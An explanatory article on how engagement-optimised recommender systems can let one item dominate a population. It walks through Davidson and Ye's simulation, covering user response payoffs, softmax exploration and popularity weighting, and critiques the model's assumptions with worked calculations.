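# Winner-take-all virality in engagement-optimised recommendation: how one item comes to dominate a simulated population

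## Background: recommendation, engagement and feedback

A recommender is the algorithm that chooses which item each user of a platform sees next, such as a clip in a video app, a product in a shop or a song on a streaming service. Most recommenders learn from engagement, which is any recorded user response to an item, such as liking it or watching it for longer. But users can only engage with items the recommender has shown them, so it learns partly from its own earlier choices. One possible result is winner-take-all virality, in which the recommender shows a single item to nearly all users and that item collects most of the engagement.

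Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated such a case. Their recommender chooses from 21 items to show 500 artificial users. For about 800 rounds the users see a broad mixture, and then the recommender sends a single item to every user for the rest of the run. By then the record of likes had changed, and so had the users' opinions, which drift towards what they watch, but the item itself was the same as in round 1.

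### What a recommender does

A scrolling video feed repeatedly scores each candidate item for the user, picks one, records the user's response, and uses it to update later scores. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the score as s(u, i, c), the predicted value of showing item i to user u in a context c, such as the time of day, the device and recent activity. The basic strategy is to recommend the item with the highest score.

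Large platforms cannot run this calculation on every item, so they first narrow the pool. TikTok describes a system that retrieves a large number of eligible videos, predicts how likely the user is to like, share or skip each one, and ranks the videos by a single score that combines those predictions. A final check replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours in the feed. On Facebook Video, the relevance score covers the top 200 videos, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*. An item removed before the ranking stage is not scored there, however much users might have liked it.

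Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) gives a practical reason why platforms optimise for engagement rather than something closer to what they or their users ultimately want. Revenue and long-term satisfaction are hard to trace back to one decision about one post, whereas a like or a skip comes immediately, for every post in the feed. Engagement is therefore a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in affects which content succeeds. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

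A recommender can score an item on individual fit, using the responses of this user or of users with similar histories, and on popularity, using the item's success with all users. The popularity weight sets the balance between the two. Suppose clip X suits a user very well (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) but has little general success (0.1), while clip Y scores 0.6 on both. With a popularity weight of zero, X ranks first by 0.9 to 0.6. With a weight of one half, X falls to 0.5 and Y ranks first with 0.6. The order switches at a weight of 0.375. If 500 users have many different favourites but all have Y as their second choice, then above a certain weight they all get Y.

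Popularity can also affect a score that has no explicit term for it. Matrix factorisation, the technique that dominated the field after Netflix's public prediction contest of 2006, represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The system learns these numbers from past interactions. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that if popular items account for most of these interactions, the learned numbers carry the imbalance into new recommendations and can make it worse.

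A recommender system can follow its scores more or less strictly. Exploitation means recommending the item that currently scores best. Exploration means recommending something else to find out how users respond to it, which usually loses some immediate engagement. The simplest rule explores at random a fixed fraction of the time. Davidson and Ye use a smoother rule called softmax, in which an item's chance of selection rises with its score, and the softmax parameter α sets how steeply. The choice is close to random at low α and almost always goes to the top-scoring item at very high α. Exploration probably both hinders and helps takeovers, because it gives neglected items a chance but also shows a rising item to users whose own history would never have led the system to recommend it.

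### The feedback loop

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the feedback loop as a process in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's output influences their next choices. An item that is shown more gets more recorded engagement, which leads the recommender to show it even more.

How far one item pulls ahead depends on details that are easy to miss. Suppose two clips, A and B, are of equal quality, and users like each one half the time they see it. By chance, the recommender shows A 60 times and B 40 times, so A earns 30 likes and B earns 20. The same details determine how the recommender divides the next 100 showings between them.

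- If the recommender ranks by likes per showing, the clips tie at 50% and A's lucky start brings it nothing.
- If it hands out showings in proportion to total likes, A gets about 60 again. The lead persists, but on average A's share does not grow.
- If it always shows the clip with the most likes, A gets all 100 showings and finishes with about 80 likes to B's 20. B has no way back, because nobody sees it.

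The users behave identically in all three cases, which differ in what the recommender counts and how much more exposure it gives an item that is ahead.

Cumulative advantage, or "the rich get richer", is a process in which past success raises the chance of further success. Sociologists have studied it since the 1960s, when Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman described how eminent scientists receive more credit than lesser-known colleagues for similar work. Cumulative advantage does not always lead to monopoly. The proportional rule above, for example, preserves a lead without turning it into total control. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which an early lead sustains itself, so the eventual winner depends on early chance. Under the third rule, lock-in occurs after one round.

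The feedback loop is hard to correct using the system's own logs because data is missing. When a user has never liked an item, the log does not show whether the user disliked it or never saw it. De Pasquale and colleagues list this as exposure bias. They also argue that better prediction would not remove concentration, because even perfect scores are used to rank items, and ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. A feed that shows one video at a time is an extreme case.

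A popular item may still deserve its popularity. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, notes that the same loop can bring a high-quality item to more people, and that it is difficult to tell popularity earned by quality from popularity created by the system. The example of clips A and B avoids this difficulty because it fixes their quality in advance, but nobody has that information on a real platform.

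### Virality from the centre

When an item takes over through a recommender, the system sends it to each user directly, so users don't need to share it or know one another. This differs from the contagion that the word "viral" suggests, in which each person passes an item on to a few others.

Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, introduced a measure that distinguishes broadcast from person-to-person sharing. They draw the tree of who got an item from whom and average the number of steps between every pair of people in it. Long chains of sharing give high values. In a pure broadcast, everyone gets the item directly from one source, so any two recipients are two steps apart and the average is just under 2, however large the audience. If the recommender is treated as the source, an item that reaches all 500 of Davidson and Ye's users has an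 average of 1.996. The simulation's "viral" item therefore scores about as low on this measure as an item can.

The broadcast pattern is also common outside simulations. Goel and colleagues traced roughly a billion postings of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. They found that structural virality was typically low whatever the size of the event, and concluded that popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast. The data predate Twitter's ranked feed, introduced in 2016, so the broadcasters were accounts with many followers, not an algorithm. Narayanan describes social media as later moving from subscription and sharing to feeds that an algorithm fills by prediction, with TikTok's For You page as the best-known case.

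Chance matters in both kinds of spread. Narayanan runs one simulated sharing network twice, with the same users and the same probability of resharing, and gets cascades that differ greatly in size and pass through different parts of the network. A recommender adds another way for chance to have lasting effects, because it keeps a central tally of early responses and uses it to make recommendations to everyone.

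### Inequality, dominance and unpredictability

Writers on recommender systems often move between three claims: that popularity is very unequal, that one item dominates, and that luck picks the winner. Any of them can hold without the others. Two numbers help with the first two claims. The top-item share is the fraction of all likes, views or purchases that goes to the single most popular item. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole set. For n items with x₁, x₂, … xₙ likes and an average of x̄ likes per item, it is

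$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of items and scales the total. It is 0 when all items are equal and 1 − 1/n when one of n items has everything, which is 0.9 for ten items and nearly 1 for a large catalogue.

Here are four ways to divide 100 likes among ten items.

| Likes per item | Top-item share | Gini coefficient |
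| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten items with 10 each | 10% | 0 |
| One item with 73, nine with 3 each | 73% | 0.63 |
| Three items with 31 each, seven with 1 each | 31% | 0.63 |
| Three items with 33⅓ each, seven with none | 33% | 0.70 |

Nine pairs of items differ by 70 likes in the second row, and 21 pairs differ by 30 in the third, so the differences add up to 630 in both rows. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 1,260, and dividing by 2 × 100 × 10 gives 0.63. A market with one runaway winner can therefore have the same Gini coefficient as one with three equal leaders. The fourth row has a higher Gini coefficient than the second, even though it has no single winner.

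The gap between the two measures widens with the number of items. In one of Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, based on Amazon purchase records covering 1,448 items, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.71 when shoppers ignore the recommender to 0.95 when they always follow it. The coefficient would also be 0.95 if 72 items shared all purchases equally and the rest had none, so a value this high does not imply a monopoly. In the simulation, demand became concentrated on a group of top-ranked items.

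An item can be the most popular without being dominant. In one run of Davidson and Ye's model with 11 items, the top item received 21.48% of the likes. That was more than twice the roughly 9% it would have received in an even split, but almost four-fifths of the likes still went to other items. The top item's share also depends on which rounds are counted. In the run with 21 items, the takeover began about 800 rounds into a 1,000-round simulation. Only a fifth of all recommendations came after that point, so the top item's share for the whole run averages the takeover with the long mixed period before it.

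Unpredictability can only be measured across many runs. Suppose the ten-item market is run 100 times and always ends with the same distribution of likes as the second row of the table, with a top-item share of 73% and a Gini coefficient of 0.63. Item 4 might take the 73 likes in every run, because users prefer it or because the rules favour it, and an observer could then name the winner beforehand. But if each item won about ten times, nobody could name the winner beforehand, even though every run would have the same share and Gini coefficient. The three leaders in the third row could likewise be the same items every time or a new trio in each run. Evidence of lock-in therefore has to come from repeated runs or a substitute for them, such as giving randomly chosen items a small early push and seeing whether the lead lasts.

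### Why researchers simulate

Real platforms rarely allow that repetition. Each has one history, and an outsider who sees a clip reach 100 million people cannot rerun that week to see whether another clip would have done as well. Outsiders also rarely see which items were candidates for a given user's feed, or how the rejected ones scored. Davidson and Ye add, in *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, that platform data have become harder to get, as companies put them behind paywalls and screen who may have access. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company examined the effects of its own algorithms.

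One exception is X, which released the source code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an analysis from a German media research institute, questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity, in part because the role of X's AI model Grok in ranking posts is unclear. Even the complete code would not show which users saw which posts.

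A simulation gives the researcher information and control that platforms withhold. The researcher knows every score, can change one setting while holding the others fixed, and can run the same population 50 times. But the simulated users do only what their equations specify, and a result may depend on an assumption that no real audience meets.

Other kinds of evidence have different limits. Mathematical theory can prove when popularity feedback must end in monopoly, but only for processes simple enough to analyse. Experiments with people can repeat the same process on a small scale, for example by letting separate groups of listeners build their own charts from the same list of unknown songs, but they last weeks at most and involve stakes lower than a creator's income. Records from deployed platforms cover real users and the real recommender, but they come from a single run.

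## A simulation in which one item takes over: how the model works

Davidson and Ye based their model on the endless video feeds of TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels. At each of 1,000 time steps the recommender shows every user one item, so a run with 500 users contains 500,000 recommendations. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca had modelled a single user in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018). Davidson and Ye extend that model to a population and add a popularity score shared by all users.

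### Users and items

The simulation covers one topic. Davidson and Ye's example is the claim that COVID-19 vaccinations are safe and effective. Each user has an opinion between −1 (complete rejection of the claim) and 1 (full support), with 0 being neutral. Users' opinions can change during a run. Each item has a fixed stance on the same scale.

An item in this model represents any content that conveys a particular stance, so a user who is sent the item at 0.1 fifty times in a row may be watching fifty different videos that all lean slightly in favour. A takeover therefore means that one point of view fills every feed, which is a weaker event than one clip reaching everybody.

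The k items sit at even intervals from −1 to 1, so item number j has the stance

$$s_j = \frac{2(j-1)}{k-1} - 1$$

With 21 items, the stances are −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1. The printed formula divides by n − 1, where n is the number of users, but Davidson and Ye evidently meant k − 1. With 500 users and 21 items, the printed version would put every stance between −1 and −0.92, whereas their text and graphs have stances across the whole range.

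Starting opinions are random draws from one of two distributions. The neutral one has a single peak around 0 and a standard deviation of 0.378. The other has two peaks, one on each side of 0, and represents a society that is already polarised.

### One step for one user

Take a user whose opinion is 0.3, and was 0.3 at the start, and suppose the recommender shows this user the item at 0.1. The user can like it, dislike it or not respond. Each option has a payoff that depends on d, the user's opinion minus the item's stance:

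$$\pi_{\text{like}} = 0.5 + 0.5\cos(1.5d)$$

$$\pi_{\text{dislike}} = 0.5 - 0.5\cos(1.5d)$$

$$\pi_{\text{none}} = 0.5 - 0.5\cos(3d)$$

The user usually takes the option with the highest payoff, but not always. The chance of a like is

$$P(\text{like}) = \frac{e^{\beta\pi_{\text{like}}}}{e^{\beta\pi_{\text{like}}} + e^{\beta\pi_{\text{dislike}}} + e^{\beta\pi_{\text{none}}}}$$

and the other two chances have the same form. The parameter β measures how reliably users follow the payoffs. Davidson and Ye set it to 9 for everyone, which makes users nearly always rational with a little room for spontaneity. In the example d is 0.2, the payoffs are 0.978 for a like, 0.022 for a dislike and 0.087 for no response, and the chance of a like comes out at about 99.95%.

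That chance barely changes over short distances and then collapses:

| Distance between opinion and stance | Like | No response | Dislike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 99.95% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 48.9% | 50.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.6% | 97.6% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 13.2% | 86.5% |

So users are quite tolerant. A neutral user will almost certainly like anything between −0.5 and 0.5, which covers 11 of the 21 items.

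Next comes the watch rate, the fraction of the item that the user watches. It depends on the product of the opinion x and the stance s:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma x s}}$$

With γ = 5, the user at 0.3 watches 54% of the item at 0.1. Because the formula uses the product of the two stances rather than the distance between them, the same user would watch 82% of the item at 1.0, despite having only an even chance of liking it. For the same reason, everyone watches exactly half of an item with stance 0, even users who agree with it perfectly. Davidson and Ye list this treatment of neutral content among the model's limitations.

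Finally, the user's opinion moves:

$$x(t+1) = \lambda\,[\,w s + (1-w)\,x(t)\,] + (1-\lambda)\,x(0)$$

This is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard 1990 model of social influence in which people stay partly attached to their original view. The bracket is a weighted average of the item's stance and the user's current opinion, with more weight on the stance the longer the user watches. The susceptibility λ is 0.9, so the starting opinion x(0) has a weight of 0.1 in every update. For the example user, the bracket is 0.54 × 0.1 + 0.46 × 0.3, or about 0.193. Nine-tenths of that plus a tenth of the starting opinion, 0.3, gives a new opinion of 0.203.

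One showing has moved the user's opinion halfway to the item. Further showings of the same item would not move it all the way, because the starting opinion keeps pulling it back. The user's opinion would settle near 0.135.

### How the recommender scores an item

The recommender has no access to opinions. It calculates three numbers for each user and item, using only the record of likes and watching.

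The first, A, is the number of times this user has liked the item divided by the number of times they have been shown it. If the user has never seen the item, A is 0. A dislike counts the same as no response, so the recommender treats an item that annoys people the same as one they are indifferent to.

The second, B, depends on w̄, the user's average watch rate for the item:

$$B = 0.5 + 0.5\tanh\big(\mu(\bar{w} - 0.25)\big)$$

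With μ = 5, B is 0.5 when the user watches a quarter of the item on average, 0.92 when they watch half and almost 1 when they watch all of it.

The third, C, is the item's share of all users' likes over the last δ steps, where δ is the popularity memory. With δ = 5, the window covers 2,500 recommendations. If users liked all of them and 250 of the likes went to the item at 0.1, that item's C is 0.1.

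A and B describe one user's history with an item, while C is the same for everybody. The popularity weight ω sets the balance in the combined score:

$$P = (1-\omega)\,\frac{A+B}{2} + \omega C$$

Softmax then turns scores into chances. The recommender picks item j with probability

$$\frac{e^{\alpha P_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{\alpha P_m}}$$

so the odds between two items depend only on the difference in their scores, multiplied by α.

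After the step above, the example user has liked the item at 0.1 the only time it was shown, so A is 1 and B is 0.95. With ω = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the item scores 0.54. An item this user has never seen, but that is equally popular with everyone else, scores about 0.07 if its average watch rate counts as zero. At α = 14, the recommender is about 700 times as likely to repeat the liked item as to try that unseen one. At this setting, a user who happens to like one of the first items on offer will therefore keep getting it, even when several others would have suited them just as well.

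### From likes to exposure and back

Users affect one another only through popularity. At α = 14 and ω = 0.5, every extra ten percentage points of recent likes adds 0.05 to an item's score, which doubles its odds against any rival whose score stays the same, in all 500 feeds at once. More users then see the item, most of those with opinions within about half a point of its stance like it, and C rises again at the next step. Likes drop out of the count after five steps, so an item needs new likes to stay popular, but a surge also counts for a lot because there is so little history to dilute it.

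An item that has collected all the recent likes has a C of 1. It is then about 1,100 times as likely to be recommended as an item the user likes equally well that has no recent likes. When an item is only moderately popular, a user's personal history still makes established favourites more likely to be shown. But when an item has all the recent likes, even a user who has never seen it is slightly more likely to be shown it than any single established favourite.

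Watching the item moves users' opinions towards it, which removes much of the remaining resistance. A user still at a starting opinion of −0.9 is a full point away from the item, which is at 0.1, and has about a 2% chance of liking it. But the user watches 39% of it, which moves their opinion to −0.55. On the second showing, the chance of a like is 70% and the opinion moves to −0.33. On the third, the chance of a like is 99%. Here repeated exposure created an audience for the item, so the recommender did not need to find one.

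This last part of the loop speeds up a takeover but probably isn't essential to it. Davidson and Ye repeated their simulations with a susceptibility of 0.2, so opinions barely moved, and still saw signs of one item going viral at α = 14. That makes sense because the users are so tolerant that a mild item can collect likes from most of a neutral population without changing anyone's mind.

### The example run

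The run that Davidson and Ye use to illustrate a takeover has 21 items, a softmax parameter of 14, a popularity weight of 0.5, a popularity memory of 5 and a neutral starting population. In the mixed phase before the takeover near step 800, the recommended content is split roughly equally between the two sides of the topic. The item with a stance of 0.1 wins, finishing more than 100,000 likes ahead of the runner-up. By then opinions have gathered close to that stance, between about 0 and 0.2 according to Davidson and Ye's conference summary.

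The item must have gained almost all of that lead in the last fifth of the run. Those 200 steps with 500 users make 100,000 recommendations, and nearly all would earn a like, because the opinion formula implies that even users who started at −1 or 1 end up within about 0.2 of the item at 0.1 if they are shown nothing else. Before step 800, the item may have been just one of several popular items. If it had an even share of the first 400,000 recommendations, it collected about 19,000 likes from them, and its top-item share for the whole run would be roughly a quarter. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since an item near the centre suits more users than most items do.

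The equations suggest that the takeover took 800 steps partly because users explore slowly. If all items are equally popular, a user with one established favourite has about a 3% chance per step of getting something untried. With five favourites, the chance falls to about 0.5%. After several hundred steps, a typical user would have tried only a handful of the 21 items, mostly whichever ones came up early, and these differ from user to user. Likes would stay spread out, and no item would have a C large enough to overcome users' habits. Meanwhile, more and more users would come across the item at 0.1 and like it, until its popularity began to reinforce itself. The run doesn't establish this explanation, but it could be tested by starting every user with a record for all 21 items and seeing whether the takeover comes sooner.

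The starting opinions only partly explain why the item at 0.1 won. Nearly four-fifths of them lie within 0.5 of that item, compared with about a tenth for the item at 1.0, so a mild item was likely to do well. But just as many users start within 0.5 of the item at 0. Early chance may have decided between the two, although one run is not enough to tell.

Davidson and Ye ran their simulations for 1,000 steps because their preliminary runs had mostly stopped fluctuating by then. But if this run had ended at step 700, it would have looked like a run in which nothing went viral. They infer from the wide spread of results at α = 14 that a takeover does not happen in every run, but some of the runs without one might have needed more time.

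### Assumptions and omissions

The score gives likes and watching equal weight, and B is centred on a watch rate of 25%. Davidson and Ye take the 25% from Boeker and Urman (2022), *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, but the evidence there is weaker than the formula implies. Boeker and Urman ran pairs of automated accounts that behaved identically except for one action, such as watching certain videos for longer, and measured how far the two feeds diverged. Feeds diverged faster when one account watched its chosen videos for 25% of their length than when it watched 75%. Boeker and Urman suggested that TikTok might treat the first quarter of a video as decisive, or that the two feeds might have differed more from the outset. Overall, they concluded that longer watching has a stronger influence.

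Centring the formula on 25% matters for the result because it gives mild items nearly the maximum B when users watch only half of them. If the formula were centred on 60%, an item watched halfway would have a B of 0.27 instead of 0.92. The item at 0.1, which hardly anyone watches much beyond halfway, would then have been at a disadvantage.

Equal weighting is also difficult to check against a real platform. In 2021, Boeker and Urman found that watching a video influenced recommendations only slightly more than liking it. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated the test in January and February 2025 and found that watching was the strongest signal, ahead of following a creator. Liking random videos produced no clear personalisation. However, when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing.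 TikTok's system may never have received them, which would make liking look weaker than it is.

The model uses the same k stances from the first step to the last, and each keeps its full record with every user. Since an item stands for all content with one stance, the model includes new videos only implicitly, and they immediately take on their stance's record. On a real platform, a new video has to build its own audience. Boeker and Urman relay a hypothesis that TikTok first shows an upload to a small group of responsive users and widens the audience only if the reaction passes a threshold. The simulation cannot represent a video that fails such a test, or one that passes and later loses its appeal.

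The simulated users also don't get bored. Their chance of liking an item is as high on the two-hundredth showing as on the first, and higher if their opinion has moved closer to the item. Real users seem to want variety. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, combined a study of 68 TikTok users with donated histories covering more than 2.65 million videos. They found that people like to see the topic change, that their interests never settle, and that feeds became more individual over time rather than converging on trending content, which is the opposite of what happens in the simulation after step 800.

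The comparison is not exact, because Masood and colleagues measured topics and the simulation has only one. A person could see the same view of vaccines for months without tiring of it if posts about cooking and football came in between. Still, users would tire most of the leading item, because they see it most. TikTok's similarity check would also work against a feed filled with one item, and the model has no equivalent.

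Users in the simulation have no contact with each other, and no creators respond to what does well. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models both effects: users influence the people they are connected to, and creators shift their content towards the audience the recommender sends them. When that recommender only maximises the match between content and opinion, creators form separate clusters rather than converging on one position. This doesn't contradict the takeover in Davidson and Ye's run, because the later model's recommender has no popularity score and chooses content by its closeness to a target set for each user. It does show that fixed stances are a substantial simplification. If creators could change stance, many would presumably shift towards 0.1 once that stance began to win.

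The recommender does not recognise groups of similar users, and this is the omission that bears most directly on why a single item wins. In TikTok's example, a person who has engaged with two of the same videos as someone else may be shown a third that the other person engaged with. In Davidson and Ye's model, C pools the likes of all 500 users, so an item that is a hit with one camp gets the same boost in every other camp. With more than two items, they never saw two go viral at once among users with different opinions, and they think this pooling is the likely reason. They suggest adding a method that finds groups of users who behave alike, which could let a different item win in each group.

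## Simulation results: which recommender settings produce a single winner

Davidson and Ye varied four settings of their recommender: the softmax parameter α, the number of items k, the popularity weight ω and the popularity memory δ. They ran the model 50 times at each combination they tried, for both the neutral and the polarised starting population.

| What varied | Values | Fixed settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
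| α | 2 to 20, in steps of 2 | k = 21, ω = 0.5, δ = 5 |
| k | 2 to 11, then 21 (41 and 101 in a supplement) | α = 7, ω = 0.5, δ = 5 |
| ω | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | α = 7, k = 11, δ = 5 |
| ω and δ together | ω from 0 to 1; δ from 1 to 1,000, in steps of 10 | α = 7, k = 11 |

Only the last study maps the top-item share. In the other three, the evidence for takeovers comes from single example runs and two indirect signs. One is an average watch rate near 50%, the rate at which every user watches perfectly neutral content. The other is a fall in polarisation, which happens when everyone watches the same mild item.

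### Exploration

With 21 items, polarisation in the neutral population mostly rises with α but dips at α = 14. Davidson and Ye attribute the dip to runs in which one item went viral. The run won by the item at 0.1 used α = 14. Their example run at α = 18 has no single winner. Likes spread over many items, and each user keeps getting the kind of content they liked early on.

A simplified calculation that ignores popularity helps to explain why takeovers favour the middle of the range. Take a user who has liked one item every time and watches 55% of it, and who has never seen the other 20. With ω = 0.5, the favourite scores 0.488 and each untried item scores 0.019. The chance that the next recommendation is something untried is then

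$$P(\text{untried}) = \frac{20}{20 + e^{0.469\alpha}}$$

The table shows this alongside the strength of the popularity feedback, which also depends on α. Its last column compares two items that a user likes equally, one with all the recent likes and one with none.

| α | An untried item comes up once in | Odds in favour of the popular item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.1 steps | 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 2.3 steps | 33 to 1 |
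| 10 | 6.5 steps | 150 to 1 |
| 14 | 37 steps | 1,100 to 1 |
| 18 | 230 steps | 8,100 to 1 |

At α = 18 popularity feedback is very strong, but users try few new items. If each new discovery becomes another favourite, a user has tried only about three items by the end of the run, compared with about six by step 800 at α = 14. Users therefore settle on separate favourites before most of them have come across a common one. Popularity cannot easily overcome this, because with ω = 0.5 an untried item needs a lead of 94 percentage points in recent likes to match an established favourite's score, whatever the value of α.

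Once a leader emerges at α = 14, it can reach the remaining users fairly quickly. If it is 50 points ahead of every other item in recent likes, the recommender would show it about once in 23 steps to a user who has one favourite and has never seen the leader. Without that lead, the recommender would show the same user any particular untried item about once in 730 steps.

At low α, users try many items, but no item keeps its lead. A neutral user likes about 11 of the 21 items. In a simplified case, the user likes those 11 equally, one of them has received every recent like, and the calculation leaves out the other ten items. At α = 7, the leading item gets 77% of the next round of recommendations. If popularity depends only on the previous round, its share then falls to 58%, 39% and 24% over the next three rounds, and eventually matches that of the other liked items. A longer memory slows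 this decline but doesn't stop it. At α = 14, the same item would keep about 99% of recommendations.

So a takeover needs an α high enough for a lead to sustain itself and low enough for users to find the leader in time. This would fit a range of values around 14, but the edges of that range are unknown because the nearest values Davidson and Ye tried are 12 and 16. The upper edge probably depends on the run's length, since users who explore slowly would find more favourites in common in 10,000 steps than in 1,000.

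Davidson and Ye do not report what fraction of runs at α = 14 had a takeover. The fraction cannot be inferred from the wide confidence intervals at that setting, because if runs come in two distinct kinds, 10 takeovers in 50 runs produce the same spread as 40 in 50.

An average over two kinds of run may also describe neither. For this reason, Rossi, Polderman and Frasca separately analysed the two groups of runs in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, where one of two opposite items came to dominate each run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with different random seeds, argues more generally that researchers should characterise the variation between runs and not average it away. A list of the 50 top-item shares at α = 14 would be enough to answer the takeover question,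 preferably with the shares counted over the last 100 steps so that late takeovers show up fully.

### Number of items

The number of items matters mainly because it changes how many suit the same user. In this study α is 7, ω is 0.5 and δ is 5.

With two items, at −1 and 1, users have no mild option. They split into two camps, and both items do well. The popularity term does little to change this, because for a user with a strong record on one side, the item on the other side would need an overwhelming lead in popularity to score higher.

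Adding a third item at 0 changes the result. That item consistently goes viral, whether the population starts neutral or polarised. Neutral users almost never like an item a full point away, so the middle item has no serious competitor among them. Users further out watch half of the middle item when it is shown to them, which draws most of them close enough to like it.

With four items, at −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, one item can still take over, but neutral users now like both of the mild ones. The model treats the two sides of the topic identically and the starting distributions are symmetrical, so the items at −0.33 and 0.33 should win equally often, with chance determining which one wins in a given run. With three items, one item also dominates, but the winner is predictable. Davidson and Ye describe both cases as viral content, but early luck plays a real part in determining the winner only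 in the four-item case.

With 11 items, a neutral user likes the five at 0, ±0.2 and ±0.4. In the example run, the item at 0 still comes first, but with only 21.48% of likes. Most of that lead can be explained without popularity feedback. Davidson and Ye draw the starting opinions from a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 0.378, which puts 18.6% of users closer to 0 than to any other item. The item at 0 would get that same share of likes if every user liked only the nearest item, and equally often. Davidson and Ye also observe that the likes in this run follow the spread of starting opinions.

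They conclude that content typically does not go viral when k is 11 or more, but that result holds at α = 7 and is not a general limit. In their study of α, which used 21 items and the same ω and δ, a takeover sometimes occurs at α = 14. More items mean more competitors for the same user, but a higher α multiplies the odds in favour of the leader, so a catalogue too varied for a takeover at one α can have one at a higher α.

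At α = 7, increasing the number of items from 21 to 101 hardly changes the results. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan studied the limiting case, in which content can take any stance, in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023). Their recommender keeps its current recommendation until exploration finds one closer to the user's opinion. The closer the current match, the less likely it is to be replaced. Their model has no popularity score, so it can explain why users settle on individual matches but not what would draw them all to one item.

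### Popularity weight

At α = 7, k = 11 and δ = 5, the outcome changes near ω = 0.5. Below that value, polarisation increases over a run, as expected if users mostly get content near their own opinions. Above it, polarisation falls and the average watch rate approaches 50%. From this, Davidson and Ye conjecture that one mild or neutral item always goes viral above ω = 0.5. Their separate maps of the top-item share support this. No item goes viral when ω is below 0.5, except at δ = 1.

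The scoring rule suggests why the change comes near the middle. For a user with a well-liked favourite, an item the user has never responded to must be popular enough to make up for its weaker personal fit. If that item has all the recent likes, it ties with the favourite at ω = 0.48 and outranks it only at higher values of ω.

To take over, an item also has to keep its lead over other items that users like. Suppose a neutral user likes five of the 11 items equally, one of those five has every recent like, and the other six items can be ignored. At ω = 0.4, the leader gets 80% of the next recommendations, then 67%, then 57%, and eventually falls to an even share of 20%. At ω = 0.6, it gets 94% at first and settles at 91%. The switch between these two outcomes comes at about ω = 0.51 in this simplified version. That is close to the simulated result, but partly by luck, because the calculation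 leaves out more than half the items and every user who isn't neutral.

The same calculation suggests that the run with 11 items came close to producing a lasting winner. At ω = 0.5, a leader would lose its position only slowly, and a slightly higher popularity weight would let it stay. But the changeover at 0.5 is specific to α = 7 and 11 items. At α = 14, even ω = 0.4 would let a leader keep about 98% against four equally liked rivals, though users' slower exploration might prevent a leader from emerging.

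### Popularity memory

Popularity memory controls how quickly an item's popularity score can move. Davidson and Ye varied δ together with ω, at α = 7 and k = 11, and recorded what fraction of all likes in a run went to the top item. They report three patterns, with little difference between the two starting populations:

- At δ = 1, one item goes viral.
- With a longer memory, the top-item share drops sharply, and no item goes viral when ω is below 0.5.
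- As δ grows further, a takeover needs a higher ω.

They attribute the first pattern to lock-in. When δ is 1, popularity depends only on the likes from the previous step, at most 500 of them, so older likes that might favour a different item don't count. The recommender fixes on whichever item got the most likes in that step.

Mathematical work gives this explanation some support. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, analysed a different model that also measures popularity over only the last step. When channel quality plays no part, one channel eventually gets all the engagement permanently, because the others have no recent popularity to attract anyone. But they show that a small contribution from quality, or a little exploration by the platform, is enough for the system to eventually leave this state.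 The Davidson and Ye recommender includes both exploration and personal fit, so a one-step memory does not guarantee permanent lock-in there.

If the recommender follows the printed equations, lock-in at δ = 1 cannot hold for every popularity weight. At ω = 0, popularity drops out of the score. At ω = 0.1, an item with every like from the previous step is only twice as likely to come up as an equally liked item with none, which is far too little to overcome 500 separate histories. Davidson and Ye state the result without an exception for low ω. Either they did not mention the exception or their code departs from the equation. The result is therefore less secure than the shift near ω = 0.5, which has a clear mechanism.

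The position of the sharp drop is also uncertain, because the maps increase δ from 1 in steps of 10. They skip everything between 1 and 11, including the value of 5 used in the other studies. In the separate study of ω, which used δ = 5, polarisation already rises when ω is below 0.5, so the lock-in at low popularity weights has probably disappeared by δ = 5.

Short memory makes recommendations more volatile in other models. Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016), in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, simulated buyers who follow recommendations a fifth of the time and their own fixed tastes otherwise. The chance of recommending a given product settles when recommendations draw on a person's whole purchase history, but keeps fluctuating when they draw on only the last 100 purchases, because small differences in recent sales then change it considerably.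 The product's market share still converges because fixed tastes decide four-fifths of purchases, so volatile recommendations don't have to lead to one product taking over.

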